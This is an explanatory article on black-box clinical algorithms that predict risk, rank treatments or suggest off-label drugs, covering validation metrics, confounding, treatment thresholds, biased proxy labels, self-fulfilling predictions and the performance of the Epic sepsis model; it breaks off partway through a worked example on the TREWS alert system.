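# Black-box clinical algorithms that direct care: predicting risk, choosing between treatments, and suggesting off-label drugs

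## What a black-box clinical model is, and the three ways it can direct treatment

A black-box clinical model is a computer program that takes in data about a patient and returns advice relevant to treatment, but nobody, including its developers, can fully explain or follow how it reaches that advice. Developers build these models with machine learning, in which a program processes the records of many past patients and adjusts itself until its outputs fit what happened to them. The model's output for a new patient is a suggestion that the physician is free to ignore.

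A hypothetical 64-year-old woman visits a clinic for heart failure. One model estimates her risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next thirty days at 20%. Another compares two standard heart failure drugs and ranks drug A above drug B for her. A third suggests a drug that regulators have approved for gout but never assessed for heart failure. Her physician could see all three outputs on the same screen and in the same typeface, although the evidence needed to support each one differs greatly.

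### Price's definition

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II brought the idea of black-box medicine into American health law. *Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2015) defines it as "the use of opaque computational models to make decisions related to health care". Price contrasted it with what he called explicit personalized medicine, in which researchers find a fairly simple link between a patient's biology and the response to a treatment, explain it, and confirm it in clinical trials.

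Warfarin is his main example. It prevents blood clots, but too much causes heavy bleeding and too little may not work, and patients break it down at different speeds. Physicians used to find the right dose by trial and error, guided by age, weight and sex. Researchers then traced much of the difference between patients to two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1. A dosing calculator that combines those genes with clinical factors accounts for 53% of the variation in patients' response. Another example is trastuzumab (Herceptin), which helps some breast-cancer patients whose tumours have too much of a receptor called HER2. In other patients, the side effects outweigh any benefit. With both drugs, a physician can explain the treatment decision in a sentence.

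Price argues that explicit medicine can't handle outcomes that depend on dozens of interacting variables, because a trial large enough to test them all would cost too much. He cites a team that used 5,000 genes to distinguish, with very high accuracy, two types of lung tumour that respond best to different therapies. The team was less successful at predicting the spread of breast cancer. Black-box medicine would use rules with 5,000 terms even though no physician could recite them.

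### Opacity and secrecy

A model learned from patient records can be transparent. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) gives a simple example: sort a large group of patients into ten bands by blood pressure, then calculate what fraction of each band suffered heart failure within the year. To predict a new patient's risk, a physician measures the patient's blood pressure and looks up the band in the resulting table. Black-box models also make predictions from patient data, but they use a rule that nobody can read off a table. Price describes two ways this happens.

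Nobody can state the rule that a neural network uses. The network consists of layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, which pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right often enough. One network that Price cites had 1,000 units in its hidden layer, learned from 62,219 mammography findings, and classified breast-cancer risk better than trained radiologists. An engineer could print out every connection strength but could not read from them a rule for classifying breast-cancer risk. Price compares the network to an experienced radiologist who can tell a tumour from a harmless shadow but cannot explain how she does it.

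A random forest combines many decision trees, each a chain of branching questions about the patient, with controlled variation between the trees. It is opaque in a milder way, because its developers can list the factors involved and how much each one counts, as researchers did when they used random forests to classify Alzheimer's disease from clinical data, images and genetic information. But if the list has fifty interlocking factors, current science cannot explain it and a trial cannot separate their effects, so the model is still opaque in practice. *Describing Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2015) concedes that the difference between the two forms of opacity matters little for treating patients; it matters mainly for patent law, which requires an inventor to describe the invention.

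*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better* attributes the choice of black-box models to a belief that reality is too complex for a readable model, and that the best predictions come from giving up readability. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile has to be judged separately for each model.

Price distinguishes commercial secrecy, where developers choose not to share how a model works, from a black box, where they cannot. A regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but developers cannot disclose an explanation they do not have. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* reports a later scheme by Ferretti and colleagues that also separates lack of disclosure from two deeper kinds of opacity. Hospitals often face both secrecy and a black box at once, because companies tend not to disclose how they developed and tested their models. That information may be more useful than the inner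 workings to a hospital deciding whether to trust a model.

Some models also keep learning after release, so a hospital may test one version and later receive advice from another. *Big Data and Black-Box Medical Algorithms* (Price, 2018) describes the new techniques as often "both opaque and changeable".

### The uses, and the claim behind each

The three suggestions made to the woman with heart failure follow a list in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017), a book chapter on the liability of physicians and hospitals. Price writes that algorithms can guide care by predicting unknown risks, selecting the right drug, suggesting a new use for an old drug, or triaging patients to save resources.

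Triage is a separate use, because a model that ranks patients for an intensive-care bed or a donated organ allocates a scarce resource without indicating what the physician should prescribe. Such models can still do harm. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* describes the best-known case, Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a widely used algorithm for finding patients with complex care needs. Its designers had used past health costs as a proxy for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

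The other uses bear directly on treatment. A physician who relies on a risk score accepts that an event will happen to the patient, or at least that it will happen to about one in five similar patients. A physician who relies on a ranking of two standard drugs accepts that one will work better than the other for this patient. With the gout drug, the physician accepts that it works for a condition nobody has tested it on.

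### Checking a risk score

Anyone can check a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true. In a hypothetical example, the admission model scores 1,000 clinic patients and flags everyone above a chosen cut-off. After thirty days, the clinic checks which patients went into hospital.

| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
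| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged. Here it flagged 40 of the 50 patients who were admitted, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom it flagged, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the event, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The other 95 flags, about 70%, were false alarms.

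Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose the same model is used in a healthier clinic, where only 10 patients in 1,000 go into hospital, and its sensitivity and false-positive rate don't change. It now flags 8 of those 10 patients and 99 of the other 990, so its positive predictive value drops to 8 in 107, about 7.5%. A vendor who quotes only sensitivity leaves out positive predictive value, which staff on a busy ward will notice first.

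Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC). If the event is hospital admission, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

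Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of all patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the predicted risk for the woman with heart failure would fall from 20% to 10%, and a physician who intervenes at 15% would not treat her.

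Good results on the developers' own patients are weak evidence for a model, because it may have learned a quirk of the place that supplied the data. External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays and performed very well until researchers tried it elsewhere. The model had picked up traces of the X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of reasoning from mechanisms in medicine, attributes the work to Zech and colleagues and says the model recognized which hospital had taken the image. On either account, the shortcut helped only where the model was developed, and a high AUC there did not reveal the problem.

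### Why comparing two drugs needs more

The woman will take either drug A or drug B, so waiting to see how she does will not show what the other drug would have done for her. A model has to estimate that from the outcomes of other patients, whose physicians had reasons for choosing the drugs they did.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 past patients, half were mildly ill and half severely ill. Over some period, 5% of the mild cases and 25% of the severe ones went into hospital whether they took drug A or drug B, so the two drugs were equally good. But physicians gave drug A to 400 of the mild patients and 100 of the severe, and drug B to everyone else. The 500 patients on drug A therefore had 45 admissions (9%), while the 500 on drug B had 105 (21%). If the records don't include a good measure of severity, a model trained on them will favour drug A for everybody.

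This is confounding, a false link between treatment and outcome that arises because the patients given the treatment were sicker or healthier than the others. More records of the same kind would make the model's estimate more precise without correcting it. The same records could still support a decent risk score, because patients on drug B are in fact more likely to need a bed. *Big Data and the Study of Social Inequalities in Health* argues more generally that big-data methods mostly find correlations for prediction, and that intervening on a factor is likely to be pointless until researchers know whether it causes the condition. For the same reason, a high risk score does not show that treating the patient will help.

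The standard remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. With enough patients, mild and severe cases spread evenly across both drugs, and the false advantage of drug A disappears.

Price doubts that trials can do this for black-box advice. A suggestion tailored to a very particular profile applies to so few people that it is hard to gather enough of them to compare. He allows that firms could, and probably should, run a trial of a whole algorithm, comparing patients treated as the algorithm advises with patients treated as physicians ordinarily would. Such a trial would show whether following the model helps on average, but not whether drug A was right for this woman.

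### Why an untested use needs more again

Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a disease or patient group, or at a dose, that its approval does not cover. It is lawful and common in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* says clinicians may generally prescribe this way when they judge it medically appropriate, but reminds patients that the agency has not found the drug safe and effective for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) says the practice is sometimes reasonable, for example when a child needs a drug that its maker tested only in adults, and puts more than half of cancer-drug use off-label. Price cites a lower figure, 30%, for ten patent-protected chemotherapies given by infusion.

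Plenty of off-label prescribing therefore has experience or research behind it, and uses that "nobody has tested" are the extreme case. An FDA request for information, quoted in LexBlog's *off label notes* (2026), distinguishes between candidate uses with some preliminary signal in patients and those with only preclinical signals, meaning signals from laboratory or animal work.

An algorithm can propose off-label uses from anywhere along this range. Price expects algorithms to find them in the health records of people who take a drug for one illness while suffering from another. He sees this as a way around a market failure. Patents protect new uses of old drugs poorly, so companies have little reason to pay for the trials. In his view, the links between drugs and illnesses must be correct but need not be explicit or backed by extensive trials, and he points out that much off-label prescribing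 already happens without well-controlled trials.

That last point shows how much weak evidence current practice tolerates, but it does not help a physician tell whether a particular link is correct. The evidence here is also weaker to begin with than in the choice between drugs A and B. Both of those are established treatments for heart failure, so if the model ranks them wrongly, the woman will usually still get a drug that works, only a less effective one. The gout drug may not help her at all. If the link is spurious, she is exposed to side effects for no benefit, perhaps in place of a treatment that would have helped. The drug's safety record also does not fully carry over to the new use because, as the FDA explains, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use.

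Price's safeguard is independent checking, in which several firms analyse the data by different methods and see whether they agree. This would catch programming errors and patterns peculiar to one dataset, but it would do much less about confounding. If the people who took the gout drug were healthier to begin with, and every firm uses records with that same bias, the firms will agree on a wrong answer.

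Opacity is less of an obstacle here than it first appears, because medicine has long used drugs without knowing how they work. Aspirin was in common use for about seventy years before its mechanism was discovered in 1971, and the action of lithium in mood disorders was still unknown when Price wrote. If the model suggests the gout drug for heart-failure patients in general, researchers can test it in an ordinary randomized trial, with one drug and one disease, without understanding why the model picked it. If the model suggests the drug only for patients with her particular combination of thirty traits, researchers first have to find enough of those patients for a trial.

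## How a risk score becomes a treatment decision

A physician cannot choose a treatment for the woman with heart failure from her 20% risk of hospital admission alone. Someone has to decide how high the risk must be before a given treatment is worth its side effects. The physician also has to know whether the 20% is the woman's risk without that treatment or her risk under whatever care similar patients received in the past, because the two can differ greatly.

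### From old records to a cut-off

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. Their project shows well how a risk score becomes a treatment decision, partly because they published so much detail and because it later became a standard warning about clinical risk models.

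Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 findings from the start of each stay, such as age, other illnesses, breathing rate, blood tests and the chest X-ray. The team chose death in hospital within 60 days as the label, which is the outcome that the model is trained to predict. Anyone who left the hospital alive counted as a survivor, even if they died a week later.

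The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the records. One was a small neural network with about 600 adjustable connection strengths. Its training target was 1 for patients who had died and 0 for those who had not, and the training program cycled through the records 20,000 times. For a new patient, the network returned a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers read as the probability of death.

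A risk score becomes advice only when someone sets a cut-off, with patients below it treated at home and those above it in hospital. Various cut-offs were tested on 4,352 patients held back from training. For all eight methods, when the model classed about 30% of these patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of that group died.

The choice of cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues showed this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), using the same pneumonia data and a program that learns if-then rules. When they counted both mistakes equally, the resulting model was right about 90% of the time by calling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When they counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521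 patients whom the model called low-risk had died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group, so the second model was more useful to them despite its lower accuracy.

### The treatment threshold

The Pittsburgh clinicians chose 1% by judgment. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) had already published a way to calculate such a figure, which they called a therapeutic threshold. A clinician using it treats if the probability of disease is above the threshold and otherwise withholds treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the idea to diagnostic tests, with one threshold for when to test and a higher one for when to treat without testing.

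Both versions concern a disease the patient may already have, whereas a risk score estimates the chance of a future event. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the classic formula fails when the outcome is part of the definition of the disease, because the outcome is then counted both in the probability and in the value placed on each result. For a risk score, it is simpler to start from the event.

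Let *r* be the patient's risk of the event without treatment, and *R* the relative risk reduction, the fraction of that risk which treatment removes. Treatment lowers the risk from *r* to *r*(1 − *R*), so the benefit is *r* × *R*. Let *h* be the chance that treatment causes a harm as bad as the event. Treating is worthwhile when

*r* × *R* > *h*, or equivalently *r* > *h* / *R*.

Suppose a drug cuts the risk by 20% in relative terms and causes an equally bad harm in 1% of patients. Benefit and harm are equal at an untreated risk of 0.01 / 0.20, or 5%, which is the threshold for treatment. If the woman's untreated risk is 20%, the drug lowers it by 4 percentage points and adds a 1-point risk of harm, a net benefit of 3 points. For a patient with an untreated risk of 3%, the drug lowers it by only 0.6 points and adds the same 1-point risk, a net harm of 0.4 points.

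Sinclair, Cook and colleagues reach the same result using the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a treatment for one to avoid the event. If treatment harms one patient in 100, it must prevent at least one event per 100 patients to break even. For a treatment that reduces the relative risk of the event by 20%, their formula gives a minimum risk of 1 / (100 × 0.20), or 5%.

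The 20% reduction has to come from trials of the drug, and the harm has to be weighed according to the patient's values, so no part of the threshold comes from the model. A patient who thinks the harm is only half as bad as the event has a threshold of 2.5%. The formula assumes that the relative reduction and the harm are the same at every level of risk, which is often a reasonable starting point but sometimes badly wrong.

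### Net benefit and decision curves

A threshold settles the decision for one patient. To judge a model across a whole clinic, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. It compares the model with two policies that need no model at all, treating everybody and treating nobody. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the measure, called net benefit, as

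sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*.

Prevalence is how common the event is, and specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag. The first product is the proportion of all patients whom the model flags correctly, and the part before *w* is the proportion it flags wrongly. The weight *w* is the odds of the event at the threshold. A physician who treats at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who would have had the event, so *w* is 1/9.

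In the hypothetical heart-failure clinic of 1,000 patients, the model made 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms. If it flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, its net benefit was 0.040 − 0.095/9, or about 0.029. This is equivalent to correctly flagging 29 of the 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.950/9, or about −0.056, and treating no one would give zero.

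A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because physicians and patients disagree about the right threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, stress that analysts can draw the curve directly from a dataset, without the outside figures on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis usually needs. But net benefit counts every correct flag equally, which assumes that treatment helps the patients whom the model flags.

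Net benefit also shows calibration errors that the AUC misses. In another hypothetical clinic, 500 patients have a true risk of 4% and 500 have a true risk of 8%. The drug and its 5% threshold are the same as above. The table compares the results when all the scores are correct, half the true risk, or double the true risk.

| Scores | Patients treated | Events prevented | Serious harms | Net gain |
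|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The 500 at 8% | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Halved | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | All 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

All three versions have the same AUC, but with the halved scores the clinic does no better than it would without a model, and with the doubled scores it treats 500 people who lose more than they gain from treatment. Researchers nonetheless check calibration much less often than discrimination, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

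### High risk and high benefit

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, a clinic that treats patients in order of risk can treat the wrong people, because a patient's benefit depends on *R* as well as *r*. A patient at 30% risk whose disease cannot respond to the drug gains nothing from it and still faces the 1% chance of harm. A patient at 10% risk who responds in the usual way gains 2 points, or 1 point after subtracting that harm, but the clinic would treat this patient second.

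A high risk score may reveal little about what would help the patient. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. It gave one patient a 93% chance, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year, which no physician can change. Another patient also scored 93%, with the largest contributions coming from cancer drugs and steroids given during the last stay. Stopping those drugs to lower the score would not be sensible, because they probably indicate a cancer that is responding poorly. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model is not causal.

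Such a score can still tell a hospital whom to look at more closely, though choosing the treatment takes a different kind of model.

### Past treatment can hide risk

The Pittsburgh project ran into a more dangerous problem when its rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Cooper and colleagues' 1997 comparison of methods does not report this rule. The usual source is the 2015 paper by Caruana, who had also worked on the original project.

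Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. The pattern in the records was real, but asthma itself does not protect people from pneumonia. None of the 46 findings recorded what treatment a patient received, so the models could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

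Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would estimate their risk at about 6%, which stays accurate as long as they keep getting intensive care. But the threshold formula requires the risk without treatment, which is 25%. If a physician sends these patients home because the model predicts 6%, a quarter of them will die.

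A model can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls an unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they usually get. A physician deciding whether to provide that care needs to know how the patient would fare without it.

Cooper and colleagues had records only for hospital patients. They stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but they did not identify the asthma patients as an exception.

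The project's neural network was its most accurate model. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a visible weight. On another the gap was only about 0.02. The team still judged the network too risky to use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might have learned other errors they hadn't found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have advised sending them home. Logistic regression made the asthma error too, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it.

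Later work supports their caution. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that adds up separate curves, one for each factor and a few for pairs of factors, all of which a physician can inspect. The asthma pattern appeared again, as did two patterns the original project had not noticed: lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but did not establish it. On this dataset, their readable model was no less accurate than a random forest, a type of black box, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846. They did not compare it with a neural network.

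Past care can affect a model's inputs as well as its label. The readable model predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, which suggests that physicians tended not to order the test for people who looked well. If a hospital began testing everyone on arrival, a missing result would no longer suggest that a patient had looked well.

Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk*, tested a model of this type on pneumonia patients from a Boston hospital, using data from the first six hours after admission. All of them were hospitalized with respiratory failure, so a low score means low risk under hospital care. It would be better evidence for watching an inpatient less closely than for sending one home.

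### When the label measures the wrong thing

In the asthma case, the label was death, which everyone wanted to prevent. But sometimes developers have no record of what they care about, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that usually correlates with it. The clearest example is the algorithm for finding patients with complex needs, which used health costs as a proxy for illness.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how hospitals used risk scores to choose patients for extra help. Patients in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, while doctors decided whether their patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles qualified. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.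 A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same cut-off.

Ordinary validation would not have caught this bias. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, points out that the algorithm accurately predicted costs, the outcome it was designed to predict, for both Black and white patients. The bias showed only when the researchers compared the scores with a separate measure of health, the number of active chronic conditions.

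When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with a count of chronic conditions as the algorithm's label for need, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care disappeared. This is strong evidence that the choice of label caused the bias. But the new label counts only diagnosed illnesses, so it probably still understates need among people who rarely see a doctor.

The heart-failure score is trained to predict hospital admission, a label with a similar weakness. A patient who gets worse but cannot reach a hospital, or who dies at home, is recorded as not admitted.

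### Predictions that come true because physicians act on them

A model can have a sensible label and predict accurately but still harm patients once physicians use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a better predicted chance of survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least instead of those who would benefit most.

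A hypothetical example shows how the model's test results can improve while more patients die. A hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and it used to give all such patients radiotherapy. In the slow group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The model predicts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones, both correct on past records, and the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes it easier for the model to separate survivors from non-survivors.

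The model's prediction of a poor outcome was self-fulfilling, because physicians withheld treatment in response and the outcome got worse. Anyone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The reverse also happens. If physicians give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of them have one, and the model's AUC can fall because it has helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when a model divides patients into two groups and everyone previously received the same care:

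| Policy after the model arrives | Care before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Nobody treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Nobody treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

Calibration, by contrast, would reveal that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 40% of the fast-tumour patients would survive and only 20% now do. But a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful either. A model that helps patients changes the outcomes it predicted, so some of its predictions become wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after physicians start using it, then it either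 changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

These results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Real care is also more complicated than the two groups and uniform policy assumed here. Still, the simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and physicians sometimes treat patients with a poor prognosis less aggressively. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of those patients.

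In intensive care, a risk score could also become a cutoff for treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below the cutoff, so they stop receiving ECMO and their survival worsens. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital never finds out because it no longer gives them ECMO.

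Physicians' own predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that this can happen even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway may die sooner because the doctors expected death and withdrew treatment. The records then look the same whether the forecast was right or wrong, so nobody learns from them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data from patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. This would weaken the loop but leave less data to train on. It also brings back confounding, because doctors who persist have often seen something encouraging that is not in the record.

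### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A better reply is to change what the model predicts. A pneumonia model could estimate a patient's risk of death if she goes home and, separately, if she stays in hospital. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. These estimates would give the physician the untreated risk that the threshold formula requires, and the effect of intensive care could no longer make asthma look harmless without anyone noticing.

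Such estimates need better data than an ordinary risk score. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, developers need either large, good-quality randomized trials with detailed information on each patient, or ordinary records in which no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Cooper and colleagues planned to build such models from records of pneumonia patients treated in hospital and at home. They ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital because that would have sent some severely ill people home. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, no method can determine from those records how they would have done at home, so the model should give no estimate for them.

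Readable models also help by letting physicians find and correct suspicious patterns, but someone still has to recognize them. The asthma pattern was easy to spot, but the one for chest pain went unnoticed for about twenty years. When an expert changes the weight for asthma from negative to positive, the new weight is a clinical judgment, because the data could not supply it.

Hospitals can also monitor a model after they start using it, but van Amsterdam and colleagues think American and European regulators put too much emphasis on whether predictions stay accurate. The researchers would rather hospitals track who gets treated and how patients fare. Even then, hospitals that simply compare results before and after adopting the model can mistake the effect of some other change in care for that of the model.

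They prefer a trial that gives some caregivers access to the model at random and then compares outcomes for all of their patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar test for pneumonia in 1997. They would consider their decision aid useful if physicians with access to it treated more people at home and their patients did at least as well as other physicians' patients.

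## Whether risk alerts have helped patients

Hospitals rarely test a model by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers, as van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer. More often they turn it on for everyone and compare the results with earlier years. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, searched for studies from January 2018 to August 2023 on programs that predict or recognize sepsis. Its reviewers found 8 primary studies that qualified for full review and only briefly summarized another 36, which compared results before and after a launch without a separate comparison group.

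Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It kills an estimated 11 million people a year. Antibiotics and fluids work better when patients get them early, so a model that detects sepsis before the staff do could save lives. These models recalculate each patient's risk every few minutes or hours and send an alert when the score passes a cut-off. The cut-off resembles a treatment threshold, but the alert is usually a prompt to examine the patient, and staff then decide on treatment.

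### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which is relatively easy to interpret, but Epic treated the model as proprietary and kept its details secret.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and a positive predictive value of 12%, meaning about seven in eight of its alerts were false alarms. It missed that many patients even though it flagged 18% of everyone hospitalized. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis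 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined 922,754 patients and found a similar AUC of 0.65. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A physician who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to inform them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than random guessing.

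At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This is alert fatigue, in which people who get many false alarms stop responding and so miss the true ones.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. This version is fully a black box. Hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health-care organizations still had the original.

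Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. They set the cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
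| Cut-off score (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

On the same visits, the original version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, so the new one is clearly better. But the cut-offs differ so much that a Michigan hospital using Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch far fewer cases than it expected.

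The third and fourth rows look inconsistent because they count different things. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the per-visit figure treats a patient as correctly flagged if any score passed the cut-off before sepsis began, even if that was days earlier. A nurse has to deal with each alert as it arrives, and most alerts aren't followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap in another group of patients. The model it evaluated had an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

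The lead times come only from patients whom the model flagged before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so they leave out everyone whom the clinician recognized first. The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

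Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts prevented deaths. A small randomized trial at one centre did measure patient outcomes, using the original Epic score in an emergency department and sending the alerts to pharmacists as well as physicians. Patients in the alert group had more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. This is encouraging for a model with such poor accuracy, and the pharmacists may have contributed, but one small trial can't establish whether hundreds of other hospitals would see the same benefit.

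### TREWS and the problem of prompt replies

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and in 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 18.7% lower in relative terms when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

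This comparison can make the tool look better than it is, because the speed of a reply depends on the patient and on the shift. Consider 1,000 hypothetical patients with sepsis, and suppose that the alert does nothing at all. Half of them arrive on calm shifts, where 10% die, and half on overloaded shifts, where 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly when it is calm and 40% when it is not. The results would be:

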